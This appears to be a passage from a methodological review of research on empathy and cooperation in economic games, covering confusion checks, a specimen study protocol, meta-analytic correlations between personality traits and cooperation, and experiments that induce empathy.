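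A more direct test of confusion is to tell people which choice earns them the most. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told about half of their 93 students that contributing nothing would maximise their own income, and explained why. Those students contributed an average of 8.0 of their 20 points, against 9.2 among the rest. The difference was not significant, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3.8 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect of confusion. The informed students' average is more informative than the difference, because it shows that they still contributed 40% of their points after reading how to earn the most.

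Confusion is common in public-goods games, but it doesn't explain all cooperation. Contributions to computers don't measure only confusion, since 69% of the people who passed Burton-Chellew and Guérin's question still contributed to computers. Some may have been following a habit or a norm of sharing. But people gave computers nearly as much as humans in public-goods games, while far fewer shared with a machine than with a human in the simpler tasks of *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. This difference is another reason to keep the game simple.

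For a study of empathy, the main danger of confusion is that it weakens the correlation between concern and cooperation. If that correlation is 0.20 among people who understand the game, and 40% of the sample chooses at random with the same overall spread of choices, the correlation in the whole sample is only 0.12. Confusion could also create a correlation. Someone who isn't reading carefully might agree with every item on the questionnaire, which produces a high score if few items are reversed, and then send half the money.

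Asking participants whether they understood the game is a poor check of comprehension. In one of Struwe and colleagues' experiments, only 2.8% said they had not fully understood, far fewer than usually fail a comprehension test. Researchers would do better to record first attempts at the control questions and add a round with a computer partner after the main choice. They can then see whether the correlation between empathy and cooperation is stronger among participants who passed. They must set the rule for passing before anyone sees the data, and should report results for both the full sample and those who passed.

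### Asking what people expect

A participant's expectations about the other person can change their choice even when their concern for that person stays the same, so the researcher should ask about those expectations. In the graded pound game, the researcher asks how much the participant thinks the other person will send.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin did not ask participants to guess others' contributions because they thought the question might prompt participants to match those contributions. Asking after the choice avoids this, but people may then adjust their guess to justify what they did. Someone who sent nothing, for example, may say that she expected nothing. For a study whose main result is the correlation between empathy and the choice, it is better to ask afterwards, so that the question cannot affect the choice.

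In the first round of Granulo and colleagues' repeated game, people who expected others to contribute one point more contributed about one point more themselves, and a model based on expectations explained about 72% of the variation in contributions. But these people had just filled in a table saying how they would respond to each possible average contribution, which may have taught them to match their contributions to their expectations.

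Paying players for accurately guessing what the other will send gives them a reason to think about the guess, and makes a self-serving answer cost them money. It also lets them hedge. A player who sends £1 can guess that the other will send nothing, so that she wins the accuracy prize if she loses out in the game. If players are hedging, an unusual number will send a lot and say that they expect nothing back. Granulo and colleagues prevented this by paying for the game in one randomly chosen round and for the guess in another. In a one-shot study, the researcher can choose at random whether to pay for the choice or the guess. An unpaid guess is acceptable if payment would make the instructions much longer.

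### Recording choices conditional on the other's move

In the strategy method, participants state in advance how they would respond to each possible choice by the other player, so they don't have to guess what that player will do. So that any answer could affect the outcome, the experimenter tosses a coin after both players have finished and applies the winner's conditional answers to the amount the loser sent in the main choice.

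Researchers often summarise the answers by a slope, which is how much more a person gives for each extra unit others give. Someone who would send nothing in return for nothing, 50p for 50p and £1 for £1 has a slope of 1. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six OECD countries, calculated this slope after asking people what they would contribute to a public good if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 units.

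The slope is a poor measure for testing empathic concern because a person who always sends £1 and a person who never sends anything both have a slope of zero. The amount people send when the other player sends nothing is more useful, because fairness and reciprocity then give them no reason to be generous.

The method's weakness is that a column of boxes suggests to people that their answers should differ. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, 64 people played with computers and saw boxes already filled with zeros, and 70% of them changed the zeros and so paid money to the computers. The conditional questions should therefore come after the main choice. If people give nearly the same conditional answers for a computer partner as for a human one, those answers are not good evidence of concern for the partner.

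### Order and delay

Filling out an empathy questionnaire just before the game may prompt people to act in line with their answers. If half the sample plays the game first, this effect should make the correlation between empathy and cooperation stronger in the half that fills out the questionnaire first, but only a very large sample would reveal the difference. With 100 people in each order, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two correlations is about 0.28, which is larger than most correlations in this field.

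A gap of several days between the questionnaire and the game is therefore more useful. It should reduce accuracy only a little, since empathic concern scores correlated at about 0.7 over two months in Davis's data. Some people won't come back, and the researcher should compare their scores with those of the people who do. If less empathic people drop out more often, the remaining sample will have a narrower range of scores and probably a weaker correlation between empathy and cooperation.

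Within the game session, the main choice should come before any other task, and nobody should learn any result until the end.

### A specimen protocol

The following design uses the graded pound game, with a K of 0.60. Participants complete both parts online under a code number.

| Day | What participants do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer the empathic concern and perspective-taking items, and short scales of politeness and honesty-humility; give their age and sex | 8 |
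| 8 | Read the instructions for the main choice | 3 |
| 8 | Answer five control questions, with two attempts at each before seeing the answer explained | 4 |
| 8 | Main choice: send another participant between nothing and £1, in steps of 10p | 1 |
| 8 | Guess how much the other participant sent | 1 |
| 8 | Say how much they would send if the other sent nothing, 50p or £1 | 2 |
| 8 | Make the main choice again with a computer that sends a random amount, knowing that nobody receives what they send | 2 |
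| 8 | Rate their sympathy for someone in a short story; say whether they believed that the other player was real and that their choices were private | 3 |

The control questions (correct answers in parentheses) ask what each player earns if neither sends anything (£2 each) and if only you send £1 (£1 for you and £6 for the other). They then ask which amount earns you the most if the other sends £1 and if the other sends nothing (£0 in both cases), and which amount from you earns the other the most (£1). The last three questions cover both sides of the dilemma. Pointing out that sending nothing pays best might make some people more selfish, but Granulo and colleagues found no significant effect of saying so outright.

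Participants receive £2 for the first session and £3 for the second, plus their earnings from one of four paid tasks: the main choice, the guess, the conditional answers or the computer round. Once everyone has finished, the software pairs people at random and draws one task for each pair. A guess within 10p of the true amount earns £4, and any other guess earns £2. If the software draws the conditional answers, it rounds the other player's main choice to £0, 50p or £1, whichever is nearest.

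The main choice counts whenever the draw picks it, and half the time when the draw picks the conditional answers, so it has a three-in-eight chance of counting. On average, sending £1 therefore directly costs the sender 37.5p and gives the other player £1.50. The ratio is still one to four, so the threshold for λ remains 0.25, provided that participants learn about the conditional questions only after making the main choice. If they knew earlier, some might send more, hoping for a more generous conditional answer from the other player. Payments average between £8 and £9 a person, or about £1,700 for 200 people.

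## What studies of trait empathy and cooperation have found

People who describe themselves as more empathic are a little more generous in economic games. It is much less certain that they also cooperate more in one-shot social dilemmas, because few researchers have measured both empathy and cooperation in these dilemmas. Most of the evidence comes from Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis of 770 studies.

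Thielmann and colleagues included studies in which adults completed a personality measure and played at least one of six games with another person, or with a partner they believed to be a person. Researchers who measure several traits often publish only some of the correlations, so the team asked 385 authors for missing results, and 196 supplied them. At the time, 55% of the correlations in the analysis were unpublished. The average participant was 26 years old, and almost three quarters of the studies took place in a laboratory.

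### Empathy in six games

Across all the games, empathy correlated at 0.12 with generous or cooperative behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15). This estimate comes from 48 samples with 9,252 people and corrects for the unreliability of the questionnaires. Before that correction, the average correlation was 0.11. The true correlation seems to vary between studies, and Thielmann and colleagues estimate that it would lie between 0.01 and 0.22 in 95% of new studies.

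Nearly three quarters of these participants played a dictator game and only about one in ten played a social dilemma, so the figure of 0.12 mainly reflects giving money away.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The supplement to the meta-analysis gives separate results for each role. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires.

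| Game and role | Samples | People | Correlation with empathy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 31 | 6,711 | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Trust game, returning money | 4 | 681 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Ultimatum game, proposing | 7 | 1,614 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Trust game, sending money | 10 | 2,295 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Ultimatum game, responding | 12 | 1,812 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
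| All social dilemmas | 9 | 920 | 0.08 | −0.00 to 0.15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 426 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.14 |
| Public-goods game | 5 | 590 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

The two highest correlations are for dictators and for people returning money in a trust game. Players in both roles decide alone how to divide the money, so they know exactly what each choice will do for the other person. In a social dilemma, the outcome also depends on someone else's unknown choice, so trust and guesswork can affect the decision. Thielmann and colleagues found that empathy's correlation was significantly lower in social dilemmas than in the dictator game, and also lower for people sending money in the trust game.

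Expectations may plausibly explain this, but that has not been established. Thielmann and colleagues had predicted that empathy would matter as much in social dilemmas as in the dictator game. The explanation based on expectations came after the results, so it needs to be tested with new data.

The near-zero correlation for responders in the ultimatum game is easier to understand. Accepting an offer counts as generous, but it also pays more than rejecting it, so selfish people have a reason to accept too.

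Participants in von Bieberstein and colleagues' study expected more generosity from people described as more empathic. The positive association in the dictator game gives this expectation some support, but it is only 0.15, so a person's empathy score weakly predicts how much that person will give.

### The nine samples with social dilemmas

The estimated correlation for social dilemmas is 0.08, or 0.07 before correction, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The nine samples average about 100 people each. If the true correlation is 0.07, a sample of 100 people will usually produce a result between −0.13 and 0.26. One laboratory could therefore report a clear positive link and another a negative one even if their participants did not really differ.

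The separate figures for the prisoner's dilemma (0.04) and the public-goods game (0.10) do not establish that the games differ. Each is based on only five samples, and the two confidence intervals overlap for about two thirds of their length. The prisoner's dilemma data, from 426 people, rule out a strong link with empathy but are compatible with either no link or one nearly as strong as in the dictator game.

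Participants in some of these nine samples probably played repeated games. Of all the social-dilemma studies in the meta-analysis, 57% were one-shot, 32% had several rounds with feedback, and 11% were of unknown format. If the empathy samples were typical, five or six of them were one-shot, with perhaps 500 to 600 people in total. Thielmann and colleagues compared one-shot with repeated games only for traits with at least ten suitable studies, and empathy had slightly too few.

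They also use "one-shot" in the looser sense, which could include a series of rounds with a new partner each time. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, cooperation declined over such a series.

Including repeated games may not have distorted the estimate much. Thielmann and colleagues examined many traits that might affect how people respond to a partner's behaviour, and found no sign that repetition strengthened the traits' correlations with cooperation overall. An exception was HEXACO agreeableness, which is mainly patience and forgiveness and correlated with cooperation at 0.07 in one-shot dilemmas and 0.18 in repeated ones. That makes sense, since a player has nothing to forgive in a game played once. But the 0.18 figure comes from only four samples, and most other traits also had few repeated-game samples, so the analysis could have missed real differences.

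In the supplement, Thielmann and colleagues also compare studies with different payment methods across all six games. Empathy correlated at 0.13 with behaviour when people played for real incentives and at 0.07 when the game was hypothetical, so there is no sign that empathic people are generous only when it costs them nothing. The correlation was 0.12 in studies without deception and 0.09 in studies with it. Neither difference was significant after they controlled for other features of the studies.

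### Which questionnaires counted as empathy

The meta-analysis has three categories that are close to Batson's empathic concern. The first is empathy, which Thielmann and colleagues define, following Davis, as the "reactions of one individual to the observed experiences of others". The second is altruism, a disposition to be compassionate and caring towards people in distress. The third is concern for others, the extent to which other people's interests guide a person's behaviour.

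By these definitions, the empathic concern subscale of the IRI could belong under empathy or altruism, and perhaps under concern for others. The choice affects the effect size a researcher would plan for, because in social dilemmas cooperation correlated at 0.14 with altruism and 0.17 with concern for others, about twice the estimate for empathy.

The correlation of 0.08 could also understate the link between empathic concern and cooperation if the empathy category included several IRI subscales. When a study had more than one measure of the same trait, Thielmann and colleagues averaged the correlations so that no sample counted twice. If a study found correlations with cooperation of 0.15 for empathic concern, 0.10 for perspective taking, 0.05 for fantasy and −0.05 for personal distress, the average would be about 0.06, less than half the correlation for empathic concern. The paper's online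 files list the measures in each category, and a researcher should check them before using 0.08 as an estimate for empathic concern.

The gap between 0.08 and 0.17 may also reflect a real difference between the traits. Concern for others, as Thielmann and colleagues define it, is close to λ, the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff. Empathy in Davis's sense is a reaction to another person's experience, and someone who cries easily at other people's troubles could still give a stranger's earnings little weight. Some of the gap could also be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

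### Empathy and other traits

The next table compares how strongly empathy and other traits correlate with cooperation in social dilemmas. Trust propensity is a general willingness to trust people, and Machiavellianism is a cynical, manipulative pursuit of self-interest. The correlations are again corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires.

| Trait | Samples | People | All social dilemmas (95% interval) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game |
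|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 182 | 29,303 | 0.28 (0.26 to 0.30) | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Honesty-humility | 27 | 5,082 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.22) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Concern for others | 38 | 7,539 | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.20) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Trust propensity | 93 | 20,477 | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.18) | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 9 | 2,966 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Empathy | 9 | 920 | 0.08 (−0.00 to 0.15) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
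| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 47 | 8,727 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Openness to experience | 59 | 11,492 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Psychopathy | 17 | 1,852 | −0.13 (−0.19 to −0.07) | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 20 | 2,156 | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.10) | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Social value orientation is a much stronger predictor, but the comparison is not quite fair because researchers measure it with choices very like those in a dictator game. Thielmann and colleagues say this similarity probably explains at least part of the strong correlation. Behaviour in one game correlates at about 0.40 with behaviour in another, so social value orientation predicts cooperation somewhat less well than a second game would.

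Even so, direct measures of how much weight people put on a stranger's payoff predict whether they cooperate. Empathy questionnaires seem to be a poor substitute for those measures.

Honesty-humility is a better comparison because researchers measure it with ordinary questionnaires. Its correlation is about twice as large as empathy's and much better supported, with 27 samples and over 5,000 people. A reluctance to exploit others therefore looks like a better predictor of cooperation than a tendency to feel for them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that politeness predicted generosity in their games but compassion did not.

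These are all simple correlations, with no other trait held constant. If empathy and honesty-humility correlated at 0.30, for example, the correlation between empathy and cooperation would fall from 0.08 to about 0.03 among people with equal honesty-humility. Among people with equal empathy, the correlation between honesty-humility and cooperation would be about 0.16. Even if the 0.08 correlation is real, traits other than empathy may account for much of it.

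The results for openness to experience are another reason for caution. Thielmann and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect curious and imaginative people to cooperate more, but found that they did, very slightly. A smaller meta-analysis by Kline and colleagues also linked openness to prosocial behaviour. If a trait with no obvious relevance to cooperation can correlate with it at 0.05, empathy's correlation of 0.08 is weak evidence that empathy itself has an effect.

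The theory did much better overall than this example suggests. Thielmann and colleagues had a reason to expect an effect for 33 of their 51 traits. Across all games, 30 of those 33 had correlations of at least 0.05 in absolute value, compared with only five of the other 18. Empathy was one of the 30, with a correlation of 0.12 that comes mostly from dictator games.

There is better evidence that callous and manipulative people defect in social dilemmas than that empathic people cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, psychopathy correlated at −0.15 with cooperation in 12 samples, and Machiavellianism at −0.20 in nine. This fits Curry and colleagues' finding that Machiavellian egocentricity was the part of psychopathy most closely linked with defection, although the difference between the two correlations is too small to prove much. For social dilemmas that were definitely one-shot, Thielmann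 and colleagues report a significant correlation of −0.08 between psychopathy and cooperation, from nine samples with 1,136 people.

### When the players' interests conflict

Thielmann and colleagues' results support their prediction that caring traits correlate more strongly with cooperation when K is low, meaning that the players' interests conflict strongly. For traits that involve unconditional concern for others, the correlation rose by about 0.02 for every 0.1 that K fell.

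Social value orientation correlated with cooperation at 0.33 in high-conflict games (K below 0.4) and 0.26 in the rest. For honesty-humility, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.15. For concern for others, they were 0.21 and 0.16, but only six samples had played high-conflict games and the difference was not significant. Empathy had too few samples to test separately.

Selfish traits showed the opposite pattern. Machiavellianism correlated with cooperation at −0.10 in high-conflict games and −0.22 in low-conflict games, and competitiveness correlated at −0.05 and −0.17, respectively. Thielmann and colleagues had considered this possibility beforehand, suggesting that such traits involve more than a lack of concern and that people who have them may create discord even when there is little conflict.

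Differences in λ alone, without any spite, could be a simpler explanation for both patterns. When cooperating requires only a little concern for the other player, most people would cooperate and the unusually selfish would stand out. When it requires a lot of concern, most people would defect and the unusually generous would stand out.

A study of empathic concern should avoid games with a very high K. The pound game has a K of 0.6. If empathy behaves like the other caring traits, lowering K to 0.4 would add about 0.04 to its correlation with cooperation, a large increase from 0.08. Lowering K to 0.2 might add 0.08, but this is less certain. Most of the studies used a K close to 0.4, so they provide little evidence about games at either extreme.

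### Checking for missing results

A meta-analysis of published results will exaggerate the link between a trait and behaviour if researchers publish correlations only when they are significant. Honesty-humility, for example, correlated with behaviour across all games at 0.22 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Thielmann and colleagues found a significant difference between published and unpublished results for eight of the 43 traits they could test.

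Empathy was not one of the eight. Its correlation was 0.12 in 21 published samples and 0.11 in 32 unpublished ones. This comparison is the most convincing of the checks because it uses actual unpublished data.

The other checks are indirect. Small studies need a large correlation to reach significance, so if researchers leave nonsignificant results unpublished, the small studies that are published will show unusually strong correlations. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many results are missing and what the average would be with them included. For empathy across all games, it left the estimate at 0.12.

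In social dilemmas, one of the tests found that smaller samples tended to show weaker correlations with empathy, the opposite of what selective publication would usually produce. Trim and fill added one imputed sample and raised the estimate from 0.08 to 0.09, which made it statistically significant. This adjusted estimate is unreliable because, with only nine samples, chance variation can easily look like bias and real bias can go undetected. Still, the checks suggest that selective publication probably did not inflate the correlation of 0.08.

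### A larger study of the same theory

A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, avoided this problem by using a single dataset with 2,479 people, 21 personality traits, and six games played for real incentives.

They tested the theory behind the meta-analysis, which links four features of a social situation to four psychological tendencies:

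| What the situation involves | What it allows people to show |
|---|---|
| A chance to exploit someone | Unconditional concern for others' welfare |
| A chance to respond to someone's earlier behaviour | Conditional concern, such as forgiveness or retaliation |
| A conflict between short-term and long-term interests | Self-control |
| Dependence on what someone else will do | Beliefs about how generous other people are |

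Popov and Thielmann estimated each tendency from what several related traits had in common. The theory places empathy under both unconditional concern, which also includes traits such as honesty-humility, and conditional concern. In a one-shot social dilemma, people can exploit the other player but also depend on that player's choice, so their concern and their beliefs should both matter.

In Popov and Thielmann's study, unconditional concern predicted behaviour in only one of the two games that gave people a chance to exploit others, while beliefs about other people's generosity predicted behaviour in both games in which players depended on someone else's unknown choice. The evidence that conditional concern and self-control predicted behaviour was relatively weak.

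The failure in one of the two exploitation games is unlikely to be due to a small sample. With 2,479 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.04. Even if only half of them had played a particular game, the margin would be about 0.06, and the study would probably still have detected a correlation of 0.1.

The study does not rule out an effect of empathy, however, because a tendency estimated from what several traits share leaves out whatever is specific to each. If warm feeling for others affected behaviour in a way that fairness and modesty did not, the estimate would miss some of that effect. But the results make it harder to argue that caring people reliably behave more generously whenever they could exploit someone.

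The finding that beliefs predict cooperation also fits the meta-analysis, in which trust propensity predicted cooperation in social dilemmas about twice as well as empathy did. Trusting people may cooperate because they expect others to cooperate. But trust propensity also correlated at 0.13 with giving in the dictator game, where a player has no need to trust anyone, so trusting people may instead be kinder, or may assume that others are as generous as they are.

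### What these correlations mean in cooperation rates

A correlation near 0.1 is easier to picture when converted into cooperation rates. The table assumes that half of all players cooperate, that each player makes a yes-or-no choice, and that scores on each trait follow a bell curve. It uses the uncorrected correlations observed in social dilemmas because a researcher who gives people a questionnaire has only their actual scores.

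| Trait | Observed correlation | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.07 | 47% | 53% | 44% | 56% |
| Concern for others | 0.14 | 44% | 56% | 38% | 62% |
| Honesty-humility | 0.16 | 44% | 56% | 36% | 64% |
| Social value orientation | 0.28 | 39% | 61% | 26% | 74% |

If you predicted that the more empathic half would cooperate and the rest would defect, you would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Even among the most empathic tenth, 44% would defect. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, where the observed correlation is 0.03, 51% of the more empathic half would cooperate, compared with 49% of the less empathic half.

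In the pound game, a partner who cooperates adds £4 to your earnings. Choosing a partner from the more empathic half instead of the less empathic half would therefore earn you about 22p more on average, compared with about 91p more if you chose by social value orientation.

In a public-goods game, people can contribute any part of their money, so the difference between more and less empathic people is in their average contribution. The observed correlation between empathy and contributions is 0.09. If players have 20 units each and their contributions have a standard deviation of 7 units, the more empathic half would contribute about one unit more per person than the less empathic half.

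Observing many choices instead of one would only slightly strengthen the correlation between empathy and cooperation. A single choice is a somewhat noisy measure of how cooperative someone is, but people who play the same game twice behave so consistently that averaging many plays would raise the correlation from 0.07 to only about 0.08. Behaviour differs more from one game to another. But even if researchers averaged each person's choices over a large number of different games, and empathy correlated at 0.07 with choices in each game, its correlation with the average would be only about 0.11.

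## Experiments that make participants feel empathy

Empathic people may also be polite, honest or trusting, so a correlation between questionnaire scores and choices cannot show which trait makes them cooperate. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing how much empathy people feel for the other player. Daniel Batson and colleagues ran such experiments in the 1990s and reported large effects on cooperation. Later studies, most of them with more participants, have found small effects or none.

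### How researchers induce empathy

In the standard procedure, a participant sits alone and learns that she will make one decision in a game with someone she will never meet. She then reads a note, supposedly from that person, about a recent misfortune such as a break-up. Some participants read an instruction to imagine how the writer feels about what happened and how it has affected the writer's life, while others read one to stay objective and not get caught up in the writer's feelings. Everyone reads the same note, so both groups know the same facts about the other player.

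The participant then makes her choice. She also rates how sympathetic, compassionate and tender she feels towards the writer, usually on a list that includes unrelated adjectives to disguise its purpose. Researchers use these ratings as a manipulation check, to see whether the instructions changed what people felt.

Researchers randomly assign participants to receive one instruction or another, so generous, honest and trusting people are equally likely to be in either group, as are people with high and low empathy scores. If the groups cooperate at different rates, the cause must be the instruction or chance, and a large enough sample makes chance unlikely. A correlation between trait empathy and cooperation could be due to other traits, because researchers can't randomly assign personality.

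Random assignment can show that the instruction had an effect, but not that it worked through empathy. The instruction might also change what participants expect the other player to do, or lead them to guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Researchers need further evidence to rule out those explanations.

### Batson's three experiments

Batson and Moran used this procedure to test whether empathy produces a genuine wish for another person's welfare. Sixty undergraduate women each made a single decision in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers led some of the women to feel empathy for the other player, had others read the note objectively, and used the rest as a control group. The instructions described the game as a social exchange to half of each group and as a business transaction to the other half.

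The women led to feel empathy cooperated significantly more than the others under both descriptions. Among the others, calling the game a business transaction reduced cooperation. Batson and Moran suggested that people feel excused from ordinary moral duties when doing business. If empathy increased cooperation by making the women feel morally obliged, the business label should have weakened its effect, but it did not. Batson and Moran concluded that empathy produces a motive separate from moral duty.

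This argument is clever, but it depends on comparing groups of ten women. One woman's choice changes a group's cooperation rate by ten percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real weakening of the effect.

Trust could also explain the result, without any concern for the other player. Someone who confides a misfortune may seem honest and likely to cooperate, so women who imagined the writer's feelings may have cooperated because they trusted her more.

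Batson and Ahmad ruled out this explanation by telling another 60 women that the other player had already defected, so they didn't have to guess. Of the women who had been led to feel empathy, 45% cooperated, compared with 5% of the others.

These percentages fit 9 cooperators among the 20 women in the empathy group and 2 among the 40 others. If the instructions had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 61 percentage points.

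This result is the best evidence that induced empathy can change choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Fairness and reciprocity both favour defecting against a defector, so neither explains why nearly half of the empathy group cooperated. In the earlier model, the instruction seems to have raised λ, the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff, above the threshold for cooperating with a defector. A wish to please the experimenter could have had the same effect.

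Empathy for one person can also reduce cooperation in a group. In *Empathy and the Collective Good* (1995), Batson and colleagues let participants give resources to the group as a whole or to individual members. Participants who felt empathy for one member gave that person more, which left less for the group.

An experimenter who wants to raise contributions through empathy needs participants to feel it for every member of the group. Suppose four people play a public-goods game in which each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, and one player cares only about herself and another member, Rosa. Contributing a unit costs the player 0.6 and gives Rosa 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if the player gives Rosa's payoff a weight of at least 1.5. If the rules also let the player give the unit directly to Rosa, a weight of 1 is enough. But a unit in the common account produces 1.6 units for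 the group, while a direct gift produces only one. Empathy for Rosa may therefore make the player more generous but reduce the group's total earnings.

### Do the instructions raise empathy or suppress it?

Researchers usually call the two groups "high empathy" and "low empathy", which suggests that the instruction to imagine the writer's feelings raises empathy. The difference could equally arise because the instruction to stay objective lowers it. McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* by combining 177 comparisons from 85 papers. In all of the experiments, participants believed that the person in distress was real, and some experiments included a group with no special instructions. The table shows how much more empathic concern participants reported after the first instruction than after the second, in standard deviations.

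| Instructions compared | Comparisons | Difference in reported concern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other's feelings, or none | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| None, or stay objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other's feelings, or stay objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine yourself in their place, or stay objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| Imagine the other's feelings, or imagine yourself in their place | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

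People who received no instructions felt almost as much concern as those who tried to imagine the other person's feelings. Most people seem to feel concern for someone in trouble without prompting, and the instruction to stay objective reduces that concern.

The estimate of 0.68 for the difference between imagining and staying objective is probably too high. Adding the difference between imagining and no instructions (0.08) to the difference between no instructions and staying objective (0.45) gives about 0.53. Also, 84% of the 107 comparisons between imagining and staying objective were statistically significant, more than studies of their size should produce, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. Different methods of correcting for missing results gave estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. McAuliffe and colleagues think the effect is most likely medium-sized, similar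 to the one for staying objective compared with no instructions.

Batson's experiments produced much larger differences in feeling. McAuliffe and colleagues calculated a difference of 2.11 standard deviations for Batson and Moran, which would put the average woman in the empathy group above about 98% of the objective group. They calculated a difference of 1.16 standard deviations for Batson and Ahmad. These figures are imprecise because only 20 women received each instruction, and a researcher who repeats the procedure should expect a smaller difference.

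Given the meta-analysis, if a group told to stay objective cooperates less than a group told to imagine the writer's feelings, the natural explanation is that suppressing empathy reduces cooperation. That would still show that empathy matters. But the instruction to stay objective may also lead people to treat the game as a calculation, whatever they feel. The cleanest comparison is with people who read the same note and receive no instruction, although the difference in empathy may then be too small to affect anyone's choice.

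### Looking for the effect again

When Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, Batson and Moran's experiment had about 300 citations but no replication. The closest later studies each changed something important, so none directly tests the original result.

Cohen (2008), in *The Effects of Empathy on Intergroup Conflict and Aggression*, a doctoral dissertation, kept the single decision but made it a contest between groups. The 356 students sat alone and voted on what their group of three should do against another group of three. They could vote to cooperate, to compete, or to withdraw, which guaranteed both groups a middling payoff. Before voting, they spent a few minutes imagining and writing about the feelings of the other group or of their own group, or thinking about the game objectively. Cohen found these rates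 of cooperation:

| Instruction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other group's feelings | 33% | 18% |
| Imagine your own group's feelings | 14% | 14% |
| Stay objective | 12% | 21% |

In Cohen's study, imagining the other group's feelings significantly increased cooperation among men but made no clear difference among women. This makes it harder to generalise from Batson's two prisoner's dilemma experiments, because all of their participants were women. The women in Cohen's study had not ignored the instruction, since they were more likely than the men to write about the other group's feelings. The result for men is also not very secure, because it depends on the choices of about eight people.

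Cohen's second experiment raises doubts about whether people usually still feel empathy for those who have wronged them. Groups learned that another group had given them a large portion of hot sauce to eat, and then decided how much to give in return. Those who imagined the other group's feelings gave less than the objective groups if they thought the sauce was painless. If they thought it was extremely painful, they tended to give more, but the difference was not significant. Perhaps imagining the feelings of people who have just hurt you draws attention to their hostility. Batson and Ahmad's participants had also been wronged, but they had read about the other player's misfortune, and each decided alone.

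Lönnqvist and Walkowitz ran a much larger experiment with a simpler game. They gave 474 German students €10 each and asked them to either keep €8 and give €2 to another participant or split the money equally. Before choosing, 240 of them wrote three sentences about how the recipient felt and how their decision would affect that person. The other 234 wrote about the previous day's weather.

The writing task raised reported empathy by 0.39 standard deviations. Equal splits were slightly more common in the empathy group (37% versus 31%), but the difference was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from about −2 to 15 percentage points, which rules out an effect in this game as large as the 40 points Batson and Ahmad found, but not a modest one.

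Lönnqvist and Walkowitz describe their hypothesis as refuted, which is too strong. In a dictator game, a participant who cared only about the two payoffs would need a λ of at least 1 to share equally, compared with 0.25 to cooperate in the pound game. An instruction that raised λ from 0.1 to 0.4 would therefore change a person's choice in the pound game but not in this dictator game.

The 6-point difference in equal splits may also be small because participants' feelings changed only weakly. If empathy caused the whole difference, one standard deviation more empathy would raise the share of equal splits by about 16 points, with an interval from about −6 to 38. The same calculation for Batson and Ahmad gives about 34 points, which is inside that interval. The comparison is rough because the games and rating scales differed, but the estimated effects of empathy in the two experiments are closer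 than the headline results suggest.

Lönnqvist and Walkowitz suggest another explanation, that empathy affects behaviour only when being kind costs little money. Batson and Moran's participants played for lottery tickets worth about $0.50 on average. The explanation is plausible for induced empathy, but Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis doesn't support it for trait empathy, which predicted behaviour at least as well when real money was at stake as when it wasn't.

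Osman, Lv and Proulx (2018), in *Can Empathy Promote Cooperation when Status and Money Matter?*, came closer to the original procedure, using Batson and Moran's instructions in public-goods games for real money. In their first experiment, 94 people read profiles of three other players. In the empathy group, each profile described a misfortune (a break-up, a car accident or a stolen phone), and participants tried to imagine how the person felt. In the comparison group, the profiles described hobbies such as swimming, and participants received no instruction about how to read them.

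Participants in the empathy group felt 0.6 standard deviations more empathy than those in the other group. Over ten rounds they contributed an average of about 52% of their tokens, compared with 50% in the other group. The first round is closest to a one-shot decision, because players had not yet seen what anyone else contributed. In that round, the instruction explained about 2% of the variation in contributions not explained by the other factors, which would not be significant in a sample of this size. Across four experiments, Osman and colleagues found only very small increases.

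This result counts against Batson more than the dictator game result does, because the experiment used real misfortunes and the original instructions, and it measurably increased empathy. It is not decisive, because contributing to a common account is an indirect way to help someone who has had a car accident, and in later rounds participants could respond to what the other players had done. Osman and colleagues also list four earlier papers that reported no effect of induced empathy on cooperation, but they list two of these among the successes too.

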